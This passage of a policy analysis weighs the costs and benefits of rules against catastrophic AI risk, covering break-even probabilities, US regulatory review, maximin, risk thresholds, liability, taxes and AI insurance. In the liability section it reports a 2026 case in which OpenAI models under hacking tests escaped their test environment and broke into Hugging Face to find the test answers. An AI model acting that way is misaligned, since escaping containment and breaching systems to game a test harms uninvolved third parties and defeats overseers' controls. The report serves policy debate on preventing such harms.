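| $10 billion a year | $5 trillion | 2.4% | 24% | loss of $7 billion |
| None | $15 trillion | 0.13% | 1.3% | gain of $13 billion |
| $10 billion a year | $15 trillion | 0.8% | 8% | gain of $3 billion |

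At a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, the rule with the delay cost passes only if the analyst counts deaths as well as lost property and output. Two people could therefore agree on the chance of catastrophe, the rule's effectiveness and its cost, and still reach opposite verdicts.

Anyone who counts deaths from the catastrophe also has to count deaths from the delay. The gain in the bottom row is $3 billion a year, the value of 300 lives at $10 million each. If the $10 billion covers only lost income, and the delay in new medicines also causes 300 deaths a year, those deaths cancel the gain.

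The yearly break-even probabilities are easier to judge as chances over a decade. A probability of 0.4% a year is about a 4% chance in ten years, and 2.4% is about 22%. The highest figure in the table, 24% a year, is a 94% chance. A rule that breaks even only if a $5 trillion AI disaster is almost certain within a decade is a bad rule on nearly anyone's view of the risk.

### Which terms matter most

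In this table, lowering r from 10% to 1% raises the break-even probability tenfold, adding the delay cost raises it sixfold, and counting the deaths cuts it to a third. The compliance cost matters much less. Increasing it from $2 billion to $3 billion would raise the break-even probability in the second row only from 2.4% to 2.6%.

Those multiples partly reflect the values chosen for the example. A 1% error in r has the same effect on the break-even probability as a 1% error in L, but errors in r are likely to be larger. Economists can argue about whether a given disaster would cost $5 trillion or $15 trillion, but there is hardly any evidence for estimating r. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, write that the effectiveness of legal and policy measures against AI catastrophes "remains uncertain". They tried to identify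 the most promising measures with a Delphi study, in which 24 American experts answered in several rounds and could revise their answers after seeing the group's. Such a panel can rank measures, but its members have no more data than anyone else on how much risk each measure removes.

A break-even probability can therefore mislead. "The rule pays if the chance of catastrophe is only 0.4% a year" sounds like a statement about the risk, but it depends entirely on the assumption that the rule removes a tenth of it. A more honest way to present the result is to solve for p × r, the amount by which the rule has to lower the yearly chance:

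p × r = (C + D) / L

This is 1 in 2,500 in the top row of the table and 1 in 1,250 in the bottom row. An advocate then has to defend the size of the reduction as well as the size of the danger. The analyst can also fix p and solve for r. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% a year, the rule with the delay cost has to remove 24% of the risk to break even when the loss is $5 trillion, and 8% when it is $15 trillion.

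Analysts can also handle uncertain inputs by drawing all of them at random many times, as Jones did for national safety spending. This shows how often a policy passes, but the result depends on the ranges the analyst chose. Break-even analysis is cruder, but it shows much more clearly which assumption is responsible for the result.

### What would have to be true

The American policy research organisation RAND published *Valuing Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* in October 2025. In it, Brian Jackson and David Frelinger explored what would have to be true for the benefits of preventing, limiting or responding to AI disasters to justify the costs. They based their scenarios on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters, with costs ranging from millions of dollars to billions or more.

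In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) says that even the largest of those incidents would be well short of a national catastrophe, but thinks that enough of them could cancel much of AI's benefit, or even outweigh it. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, where a failure in one part spreads before anyone can understand it. AI agents act quickly, and companies are adding them to systems that already fit this description.

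Frequent accidents make a safety rule easier to justify if the rule prevents some of them too, because preventing catastrophes then has to justify only part of its cost. Suppose that ordinary AI accidents cost $10 billion a year and that the rule in the base example also prevents a tenth of them. That saves $1 billion a year, half of the rule's $2 billion cost, so the break-even probability of a catastrophe falls from 0.4% to 0.2%. If ordinary accidents cost $20 billion a year, the rule covers its cost even if a catastrophe is impossible. However, the same rule may not prevent both accidents and catastrophes. For example, better backups reduce the damage when an agent deletes a database, but they don't stop anyone from making a pathogen.

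Jackson also argues that a country can gain a competitive advantage by managing AI accidents well, even if it adopts AI later than its rivals. Suppose, for example, that advanced AI is worth $100 billion a year to each of two countries. The first adopts it at once and loses $30 billion a year to accidents. The second spends a year preparing and then loses only $10 billion a year. The second country catches up in total net benefits three and a half years after it adopts AI. An analyst who counted the lost year as a cost of the rule but ignored the later reduction in accidents would overstate the rule's net cost. The example depends on the same doubtful r as before, because it assumes that the year of preparation prevents accidents.

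### How US agencies treat benefits they can't measure

American federal agencies have to analyse the costs and benefits of their largest rules, following guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) called Circular A-4. The Biden administration rewrote the circular in 2023. As *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* explains, the new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024, but OMB rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the version from 2003.

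Under the 2003 circular, agencies should put a dollar value on benefits where they can and describe the rest. If the benefits without a dollar value could change the decision, the agency should do a break-even (or threshold) analysis to work out how small those benefits could be before the rule stopped being worthwhile. For rules with yearly effects of $1 billion or more, agencies should also formally analyze the uncertainties. An agency proposing the rule in the base example would thus have to do much of the analysis in the table above.

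The change of version affects catastrophic risks mainly through the discount rate. The 2003 circular uses rates of 3% and 7%, while the 2023 version used 2%, falling gradually to 1.1% for effects in the next century. Avoiding a dollar of loss 30 years from now is worth 55 cents today at 2%, 41 cents at 3% and 13 cents at 7%. For a loss five years from now, the figures are 91, 86 and 71 cents. Most people who worry about AI catastrophes expect the danger within a decade or two, so the older circular weakens the case for AI rules much less than it weakens the case for climate rules.

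European officials have had the same trouble measuring benefits. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated compliance costs but listed the benefits, such as fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights and greater trust in AI, as not quantifiable. A year earlier, the European Parliament's research service had estimated that a common European framework for AI could add €294.9 billion to GDP and 4.6 million jobs by 2030. That estimate treats regulation as a way to increase AI use. Neither document estimated the cost of a catastrophe, although the Act now includes duties aimed at catastrophic risk. The Australian Productivity Commission's wait-and-see approach gives little weight to a harm that may happen only once.

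Leaving the catastrophe out of the dollar totals biases the comparison against strict rules, because their costs are counted but their main benefit is only described in the text. Adding a line giving the break-even probability would correct most of this bias without requiring officials to forecast anything.

### Could a cost-benefit analysis block an AI rule?

Circular A-4 binds federal agencies, not Congress or the states, so nobody could use it to block the laws in California, New York and Illinois. It would matter if Congress gave an agency power over frontier AI and left the agency to write the detailed rules.

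Such a rule would first go to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of OMB that reviews major regulations. Before 2025, agencies withdrew about 6% of regulations during this review, for all kinds of reasons. Many of the analyses OIRA receives are short and mostly qualitative, and agencies often write them after settling on the rule, so the analyses give reviewers little reason to change it. An agency that does a careful analysis may face more pushback, because reviewers can use its figures to argue for a weaker rule. Political support usually matters more than how careful the analysis is.

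A cap on regulatory costs is a greater obstacle than a cost-benefit test. In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal for every new one, and to keep the combined cost of that year's new rules and repeals well below zero. Benefits don't count toward either requirement, so a $2 billion rule that prevented $5 billion in expected losses would need the same offsetting repeals as a $2 billion rule that prevented none. But the order exempts rules that deal with national security, and an administration that wanted a frontier AI rule could probably make a good case that the exemption applied.

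After review, opponents can sue, and they challenge most large rules. Courts rule against about 30% of the rules challenged, although by one measure the first Trump administration lost about 90% of its cases. Courts overturn a rule if it is "arbitrary and capricious", which in practice means the agency didn't reasonably explain its choices. Judges decide most cases on procedure or legal authority and seldom examine the economics closely.

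In 2011, however, a federal appeals court struck down a shareholder-voting rule because the Securities and Exchange Commission had assessed its economic effects badly. But that agency has a specific legal duty to consider effects on efficiency and competition. Two years later the same court upheld a financial reporting rule whose benefits had been described but not quantified, and wrote that the law "does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable". Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran OIRA under President Obama, has suggested that even a rule costing $600 million to prevent a financial crisis would survive a court challenge without a figure for its benefits.

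An AI agency that explained why it couldn't estimate p, and showed what p would have to be for the rule to break even, should therefore be fairly safe on this ground. Its legal authority would be easier to challenge. In 2024 the Supreme Court overturned Chevron deference, which had required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. A vague instruction from Congress to "reduce AI risk" might therefore not be enough to let the agency block a model.

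### Maximin

Some scholars think governments should set probabilities aside when a technology might cause a catastrophe. The usual alternative is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The law professor Matthew Tokson applies maximin to AI in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). Tokson argues that precaution is justified when a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe that nobody can quantify, and considers AI a prime example. Governments already act on rough estimates for pandemics, climate change and genetic modification.

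Tokson also disputes the claim that AI risk estimates have no basis. An analyst can split extinction into steps and use precedents to estimate the probability of each. For example, the analyst could estimate the chance that highly capable AI is developed from systems that already outperform people in narrow tasks, and the chance that it is misaligned with human goals from cases of misbehaving AI systems and of principals who fail to control their agents. The chance that a displaced species goes extinct could be estimated from the record of species that humans and invasive animals have wiped out. Multiplying the three probabilities gives an overall estimate.

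Splitting an estimate into three chances makes it easier to criticise, but not necessarily more accurate. If the chances are 50%, 20% and 10%, their product is 1%. If each could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the product could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 8%. Tokson also relies on a survey in which, he says, most AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or its equivalent. That claim is too strong for the 2023 survey of researchers, where the median answer to the main question was 5%.

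A problem with maximin is that it ranks options only by how bad their worst outcomes are, so a rule that makes the worst outcome less likely doesn't improve its ranking by doing so. The table below extends the base example with a complete halt to AI development, assumed to cost $1 trillion and remove the danger entirely.

| Choice | Loss if AI is safe | Worst loss if AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
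| No rule | Nothing | $5 trillion |
| Rule in the base example | $2 billion | $5.002 trillion |
| Complete halt | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |

Strict maximin ranks the rule last, because the catastrophe may happen anyway and society will then have paid for the rule as well. It selects the halt whether the chance of catastrophe is one in two or one in a billion. Tokson doesn't want this result. He supported SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, as a small step in the right direction, and no one thought it would eliminate the worst case. He needs a looser principle, that governments should pay something to make an unquantified catastrophe less likely. That principle is sensible but doesn't settle how much they should pay, and break-even analysis at least narrows the range.

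The minimax regret method gives more weight to lost benefits. For each choice, the analyst finds the largest amount by which it could turn out worse than the best alternative, and picks the choice where this amount is smallest. If the only options are the halt and no rule, the halt's largest regret is $1 trillion, which occurs if AI proves safe. The largest regret from having no rule is $4 trillion, so by this method society should halt. If the halt cost $3 trillion, its regret would be $3 trillion against $2 trillion for no rule, and society shouldn't halt, although maximin would still recommend it. In a two-way choice like this, minimax regret uses no explicit probabilities but gives the same answer as assuming that the catastrophe is 50% likely, which is very pessimistic.

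### Sunstein's conditions

Sunstein argues in *Maximin* (2020) that the rule is generally a terrible idea for regulation, because it is likely to make people worse off. He thinks it can be attractive in four situations:

- the worst case is very bad and not improbable;
- the worst case is very improbable but so bad that its expected cost justifies eliminating it;
- the possible losses have a fat tail;
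- nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, a condition known as Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis may well justify eliminating the worst case in the first two situations, so maximin makes a difference mainly when there is a fat tail or when probabilities are missing. Even then, Sunstein is wary of using it if eliminating the danger would be very expensive or sacrifice very large gains. He calls possible extraordinary gains "miracles" and treats them as the counterpart of worst cases. If nobody can state either probability, a technology that might cure most diseases has as good a claim to special treatment as one that might kill everyone.

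AI could bring a catastrophe or a miracle, so the case for a precaution depends on what it costs and which benefits it gives up. Incident reporting costs little and gives up almost no benefits, so Sunstein's warning barely applies to it. A ten-year halt could forfeit a miracle, so anyone who favours it still needs an argument about probabilities.

Knightian uncertainty is also a matter of degree. Forecasters' estimates of the chance of extinction differ by a factor of hundreds, but nobody seriously proposes that it is 90% a year. If a rule breaks even at a probability of one in a million, an analyst who can't give a best estimate may still be confident that the true probability is higher.

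### When over-regulation has a worst case too

The maximin argument for caution assumes that the cautious option cannot itself lead to catastrophe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also argued that extinction probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy, reject this assumption in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread gradually, like electricity, and to cause harms like those of earlier technologies. They argue that, if so, drastic measures designed to control superintelligence would make things "much worse". For example, restricting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power and leave society relying on a few systems that could all fail in the same way. They favour policies that reduce uncertainty and build resilience by preparing society to absorb harms from many sources.

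Narayanan and Kapoor's objection works well against maximin. When every option has a terrible worst case, applying the rule means comparing those outcomes, and people who disagree about how AI works will disagree about which is worst. The objection is less effective against inexpensive measures. Incident reporting, for example, is useful whether or not AI is a normal technology, and it reduces the uncertainty that Narayanan and Kapoor want to reduce.

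In *Accelerating AI* (2010) and *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, makes a cost-benefit case against regulating AI to prevent human extinction. He argues that countries have strong military and economic reasons to keep developing AI, so a ban would mostly restrain those that obey it and could leave the most dangerous developers ahead. AI could also help people foresee and prevent other disasters. McGinnis would rather have governments fund AI safety research.

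In terms of the expected-cost test, McGinnis argues that r is small or negative and that D includes protection against other catastrophes. To illustrate the second point, suppose that AI would lower the yearly chance of a catastrophic pandemic from 1% to 0.8%. A one-year halt then gives up 0.2 percentage points of protection, so it must lower the risk of an equally bad AI catastrophe by more than that to do any net good. This is a fair requirement, but people who think the AI risk is 10% or more could believe that a halt would meet it.

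The argument about bans also predates the current industry. In 2010 a government could easily have imagined a secret AI project in an ordinary office, but training a frontier model now takes huge data centres that are hard to hide. McGinnis's arguments barely apply to requirements for testing, security and reporting, which let developers continue their work. Governments can impose these requirements and fund safety research as well.

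### Risk thresholds

Regulators of older dangerous industries often limit how likely an accident of a given size may be, rather than calculating whether each precaution is worth its cost. For example, Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds once in 5,000 years. The definitions of catastrophic risk in California and New York use almost the same number of casualties but set no frequency limit.

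A risk threshold can require more or less than a cost-benefit test would. Suppose that a site has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of killing 50 people, and that reducing the chance to 1 in 5,000 would cost $10 million a year. That would save an average of 0.04 lives a year at $250 million each, which no ordinary cost-benefit test would approve. A threshold of 1 in 5,000 would still require the operator to reduce the risk or close the site. But if the chance were already 1 in 6,000 and a $100 repair would halve it, the threshold alone wouldn't require the repair. British law combines the two methods. Operators must bring the risk below a limit regardless of cost, then keep reducing it until the next precaution would cost grossly more than it is worth.

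A limit of this kind would be very strict if applied to AI. If the tolerable frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for an accident that killed a million people would be 1 in 100 million a year. The median superforecaster's estimate for AI-caused extinction, about 0.005% a year, is 5,000 times higher, and extinction is far worse than a million deaths. A government that applied industrial standards to AI would have to judge frontier development intolerable, even if it used the estimates of people who think the danger is small.

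Regulators would also have to decide what the limit applies to. American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of one core-damage accident in 10,000 years for each reactor. With about 94 reactors, that allows roughly one such accident a century nationwide. If regulators allowed each AI model a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe and companies ran 100 different models, the total risk would be about 1% a year, the same as in the base example. Copies of one model share its faults, so it would be wrong to count them as separate sources of risk.

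Thresholds don't remove the need for probabilities, because someone has to show that the risk is below the limit. A regulator can't show this quickly from experience, since it would take about 15,000 site-years without an accident to be 95% confident that accidents happen less than once in 5,000 years at a given site. Nuclear engineers can instead calculate the chance that each pump or valve will fail and combine the results, but nobody can yet do the same for the parts of a neural network.

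In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung suggest a compromise in which developers use a limit on risk to help choose capability thresholds (test results that trigger extra safeguards), then rely mainly on those thresholds for decisions about particular models. For example, a developer might have to add safeguards once a model can guide a beginner through a step in making a pathogen, which is much easier to check than a probability. But choosing the test and the score that triggers safeguards still requires a judgement about probability, and a company that sets the score too high can comply with its own framework while running a risk that the public would reject.

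Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to leaving this choice to the industry. They trace modern risk thresholds to the first analyses of nuclear systems during the Cold War, and point out that governments have agreed on no equivalent for AI, although the acceptable level of harm to human life is a matter for democratic debate. In their view, AI companies and safety organisations have filled the gap with looser thresholds, citing an arms race and speculative existential risks. The charge about existential risk is odd, since people who take that risk seriously mostly want stricter limits. But the objection to letting the industry decide is sound, because a limit on the chance of mass death determines how much risk other people must bear, and a developer that profits from a looser limit is badly placed to set it.

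## Why require it by law: costs borne by others, liability and compulsory insurance

A safety measure can save society more than it costs and still lose money for the company that pays for it. In the base example, the measure costs $2 billion a year and saves society $5 billion a year by lowering the chance of a $5 trillion loss from 1% to 0.9%. Suppose the developer is worth $500 billion. Its owners can lose no more than that, so the measure saves them only $0.5 billion a year. Adopting it would leave them $1.5 billion a year worse off.

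Such a developer is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay for all the damage it might cause, so it has too little reason to prevent that damage. With these figures, the measure would pay for itself only at a company worth at least $2 trillion. Even the $0.5 billion may be too high, because it assumes the owners would lose the company's entire value in a catastrophe. They might lose much less if nobody could prove which company's model was responsible.

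The people harmed by an AI system may never have dealt with its developer. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where they expected to find the answers to the test. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) notes that Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI and therefore little leverage. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for shared defences, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote about the case.

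### Rivals and shared research

Competition gives a developer even less reason to adopt the measure voluntarily. For a developer worth $500 billion, a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of losing its whole market to a rival has an expected cost of $5 billion, ten times what the measure saves it in a year. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, describes a prisoner's dilemma in which every developer might prefer that all of them slow down, but any that slows down alone falls behind. A law that binds all of them removes much of that disadvantage. This is one reason a company can sensibly ask for a stricter rule than it follows, as Anthropic's chief executive has done with waiting periods.

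Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that a start-up losing money quickly is usually more afraid of running out of cash than of a rare lawsuit, and spending on safety makes running out more likely. Studies of older industries found that firms with thin profit margins tend to have more workplace injuries or less safe products.

Developers also benefit from each other's safety research without paying for it. Suppose a discovery would cost $1 billion and save each of five developers $0.4 billion. Together they would save $2 billion, but none of them would fund it alone. Keeping the discovery secret wouldn't help, since most of its value comes from the other four using it.

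### What already pushes developers towards safety

Developers have good reasons to prevent accidents that hurt their own customers. A developer whose chatbot invents company policies loses business, and one that fixes the fault gains an advantage. Lawsuits add to this pressure. According to CSIS, the cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI grew more than tenfold between 2021 and 2025, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. For harms like these, the case for a new safety law is fairly weak.

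The same pressures do much less to prevent catastrophes. Customers can't compare how well two companies guard against something that has never happened, and most of the victims would not be customers. Contracts also limit what customers can recover. For example, OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

Trout doubts that an inability to pay is the main problem at the largest companies. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each have hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets, so any of them could pay a claim of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Trout also thinks the heads of OpenAI and xAI wouldn't act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. This argument is convincing for a $20 billion accident, where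 competition better explains carelessness, but not for the $5 trillion loss in the base example, which would bankrupt any of these companies.

Reputation also gives developers a reason to be careful, but they share much of that reputation. After the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry, including operators that had done nothing wrong. A serious AI accident could turn them against all AI developers in the same way. Each developer therefore bears only part of the reputational damage from its own carelessness, and benefits when the others are careful.

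### Making developers pay after the harm

Liability law lets victims sue for compensation, and a developer that expects to pay has a reason to take precautions. The government doesn't have to know which precautions work, because the developer chooses them. If the developer in the base example could pay all $5 trillion and expected courts to make it do so, the measure would save the developer $5 billion a year, and the developer would need no further encouragement to adopt it.

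In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should award punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that the developer was also running an uninsurable risk. This would extend liability to losses that nobody could pay. In the base example, the developer could not pay $4.5 trillion of the loss, which amounts to an expected $45 billion a year. Suppose the developer causes one such smaller accident a year on average. If courts add $45 billion to the damages each time, its expected liability equals the full expected harm. If they add a tenth less when the developer has adopted the safety measure, adopting it saves the developer $4.5 billion a year on top of the original $0.5 billion, which makes the measure profitable.

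The proposal depends on how often such accidents happen. If they happened once every 20 years, the punitive damages would have to be $900 billion, which the developer couldn't pay either. A catastrophe might also happen without any smaller accident first. A court would also have to estimate the chance of catastrophe, which experts can't agree on.

Friedman would instead make the rest of the industry pay what the responsible company can't, on the model of the state funds that cover an insolvent insurer's claims. Suppose there are five developers, each worth $500 billion. If one of them adopts the measure, it saves its own owners $0.5 billion a year and saves the owners of each of the other four the same amount, because they would otherwise share the bill. The total saving of $2.5 billion exceeds the $2 billion cost. The first developer still wouldn't adopt the measure by itself, but its rivals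 would have a reason to press it to do so or to share the cost. The five developers together could still pay only half of the $5 trillion.

Friedman suggests dividing the bill by riskiness, estimated from figures such as computing power, model size and revenue. Those figures mostly measure a company's size. A large, careful developer could owe far more than a small, reckless one, and improving its security wouldn't lower its share. The other companies would normally pay only after the responsible company had run out of money, to keep companies from relying on their rivals' funds. Friedman acknowledges that bankrupting a developer could be dangerous, since less careful owners might acquire its staff and technology.

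The American nuclear industry is a discouraging precedent. Trout points out that its operators have had to share the cost of large accidents since 1975, but they set up an effective body to police each other only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so the prospect of sharing the cost was apparently not enough to make them do it.

### Taxes, trials and direct rules

A tax equal to the harm a product does to others is the standard economic remedy for an externality. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, tested it in a model with one developer and N households. Let u be what the product is worth to each user, after subtracting any harm to that user, and let e be the expected harm that each user's activity does to every household and to the developer. The developer considers only its own share of the harm, so without a tax it releases the product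 if

u > e

but release is good for society only if

u > (N + 1) × e

A tax of N × e per user closes the gap, provided that the developer and the government agree on e.

The government and the developer may disagree about the chance of harm. Suppose a product is worth $10 billion to its users and might do $200 billion of harm to everyone else. The government puts the chance of harm at 10%, so it expects $20 billion of harm and wants the product withheld. The developer puts the chance at 1%, so even if it would have to pay for all the harm, it expects to pay only $2 billion, and it releases the product. Greater wealth wouldn't solve this problem, because the developer is acting on its own estimate of the risk. Liability has the same weakness, since its deterrent effect depends on how much the developer expects to pay.

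The government could charge the tax in advance, using its own estimate. A $20 billion charge would stop the release. But the government may want a limited trial to find out whether the product is harmful, and the tax doesn't reliably limit the trial to the right size. A developer that expects good results places a high value on the trial and wants to include too many people. The right tax depends on how optimistic the developer is, but the developer has a reason to pretend to be pessimistic because that would lower its bill. With a single tax rate, some developers would test on too many people and others on too few.

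Guerreiro and colleagues propose replacing the tax with two decisions by a regulator.

1. The regulator decides whether the product is safe enough for general release. If it isn't, the developer may try it on a limited number of users.
2. After the trial, the regulator approves general release or orders the developer to withdraw the product.

In the model, this policy produces the best outcome for society without anyone having to know the developer's beliefs, because every developer is at least as optimistic as society and so wants a trial at least as large as the regulator allows. The policy also works when the developer couldn't pay for the harm, since it doesn't rely on collecting money. More than 50 financial regulators already run trials of this kind for new financial products.

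Guerreiro and colleagues object only to taxes that rise in proportion to sales. They show that a tax which jumps sharply when the developer departs from the best choice could achieve the same outcome as rules. The best choice is defined by society's beliefs, which the regulator is assumed to share. A regulator that was too pessimistic would block useful products.

For frontier AI, the most serious limitation is that the theoretical model assumes harm grows with the number of users and stops when the developer withdraws the product. The AI models that broke into outside systems in 2026 did so during testing, so a cap on customers would not have prevented the break-ins. A staged release would have to begin inside the company, with limits on what a new AI model may do there before it passes its tests.

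The government can also order developers to adopt the $2 billion measure. Unlike liability, a direct rule works on a developer that has no money or thinks the danger is imaginary. But the regulator has to know that the measure reduces the risk, and the rule can become outdated as technology changes. For example, Friedman notes that compulsory audits for models above a certain size would miss smaller models that later became just as dangerous. Direct rules therefore suit precautions that outsiders can check, while liability can encourage precautions that only the developer knows about.

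### When insurance makes clients more careful

Compulsory insurance can make a company pay each year for the risk of an accident too large for it to cover. Suppose a developer worth $1 billion has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $10 billion accident, and a precaution costing $30 million a year would halve that chance. Without insurance, the owners can lose at most $1 billion, so the precaution saves them only $5 million a year and they don't take it. If the law requires $10 billion of cover and the insurer charges the expected loss, the precaution cuts the annual premium from $100 million to $50 million, so the developer saves $50 million a year by spending $30 million.

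This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken the precaution. If it can't, the premium is the same either way, and even the original $5 million incentive disappears because the insurer pays for the accident. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers try to limit it by inspecting clients, refusing to cover risky ones, and making the rest pay the first part of any loss.

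Trout argues that insurance can reduce accidents only if something was already making companies too careless and the insurer is better placed to correct it. Trout finds the most potential in rare, large accidents that harm outsiders. Customers put little pressure on companies to prevent these accidents, people tend to ignore very unlikely disasters, and managers may expect to leave before one happens. Insurers have to take rare disasters more seriously. European regulators, for example, require them to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200.

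Insurance has a mixed record of improving safety. Trout cites evidence from environmental regulation that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes, and car insurers paid for the crash-test research that made cars safer. But a 2025 study of cyber insurance by the law scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, summarised by CSIS, found that insurers competed on price, asked few searching questions about security, and may have helped finance ransomware by reimbursing ransoms. The operators of Three Mile Island also had liability insurance, which did not prevent the accident there.

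After the accident, nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants. Their mutual insurer, a company owned by its customers, insures only institute members and uses the inspections to set premiums. Trout considers this a model for AI and wants the law to require the few largest developers to carry catastrophe insurance, preferably through a single mutual. Under this proposal, developers could not meet the requirement through a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent. A mutual would also have a reason to fund the $1 billion discovery in the earlier example, because it would collect the savings from all five developers.

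The nuclear example is less encouraging for AI because the two industries differ in important ways. The nuclear mutual mainly covers damage to the operators' own plants, which they would want to avoid even without an inspector, whereas the danger from AI falls mostly on outsiders. The institute also had the backing of a powerful regulator. By Trout's account, it once forced out a plant owner's chief executive by passing damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Without such a regulator, a mutual run by AI developers might be lenient with its members and hard on newcomers.

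### The AI insurance market in 2026

Insurers have been moving away from covering AI risks. A standard exclusion for generative AI became available for American general liability policies in January 2026, and more than 60 insurance groups have asked state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions. CSIS cites a report that regulators had approved more than 80% of these requests by April. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover because a plaintiff merely alleged that AI was used. Insurers may not use the exclusions they have permission to use, however, and AIG has said that it has no current plans to apply its own.

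Most cover for AI accidents is currently "silent", meaning it comes from ordinary policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) warns that insurers have mostly not priced this risk. Some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. Their suspicion has some basis, since the paper's lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey also expect the worries to prove exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market is growing.

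That market is still tiny compared with the risks. AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover per client, and OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement.

Insurers are wary partly because one fault could affect thousands of clients at once. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the AI models for more than 80% of deployments. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, it will pay about $100 million a year and almost never more than $140 million. If all the clients use the same model and a single fault would affect them all, it will pay nothing in most years and $10 billion about once a century. The expected cost is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital in the second case.

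Insurers also can't easily see how their clients use AI. AIUC requires clients to meet a safety standard that outsiders check every three months, and Connecticut will license up to five organisations to verify AI systems in a voluntary scheme from July 2027. Weil objects that developers who choose and pay their own verifiers will look for lenient ones, as banks did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that the verifiers will need a licence and that their staff may not own shares in the companies they check. Those rules remove the crudest conflicts of interest, but verifiers will still have a reason to be lenient because they will want repeat business.

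Excluding AI from coverage does little for safety until insurers can tell careful clients from careless ones. It may discourage some businesses from using AI, but it gives those that do use it no reward for taking precautions.

### Who could pay for the largest losses

Even a mature insurance market could pay for only a small part of the catastrophe in the base example.

| Source of money | Amount | Share of a $5 trillion loss |
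|---|---|---|
| Largest specialist AI policy | $50 million | 0.001% |
| OpenAI's reported cover | $300 million | 0.006% |
| American nuclear industry's liability cover | $16 billion | 0.3% |
| Most that insurers would cover for one company | $20 billion | 0.4% |
| Everything the developer is worth | $500 billion | 10% |
| Spare capital of all US property and casualty insurers | $1.1 trillion | 22% |

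The nuclear figure comes from the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because insurers would not cover commercial reactors on their own. The Act now provides coverage in layers. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory AI insurance modeled on nuclear insurance.

1. Each operator buys about $500 million of private cover.
2. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country pays a share, up to a fixed limit.
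3. The industry's liability ends there, and Congress decides how to compensate victims for the rest.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar scheme for AI but hold it back until there is better data on losses. It cites a sketch by Trout and colleagues that combines roughly $500 million of private insurance with an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars, and has the federal government cover losses above that. The insurance and the fund would be more than enough for most accidents, but would leave the government to cover more than 99% of a $5 trillion loss.

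The nuclear scheme would also be hard to copy. Reactors are at known sites and an accident at one is easy to recognise, whereas a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses in different industries. The law would have to define in advance which events the scheme covers. The drug company Merck and its insurers spent years in court over whether a 2017 cyberattack was an act of war, with about $1.4 billion at stake.

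Catastrophe bonds could add some private money. An insurer sells the bonds to investors and pays them a high rate of interest. If a specified disaster happens, the investors lose their money and the insurer uses it to pay claims. The money is already in a separate account, so the investors can't fail to pay. But the whole market for such bonds is tens of billions of dollars, which is also far too small for the base example.

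The interest on these bonds would give a rough market estimate of the risk. Investors who accepted an extra 2% a year to bear the risk of a total loss would probably think its yearly chance was below 2%. The method fails for human extinction, because investors would take the interest and ignore a disaster after which money would be useless.

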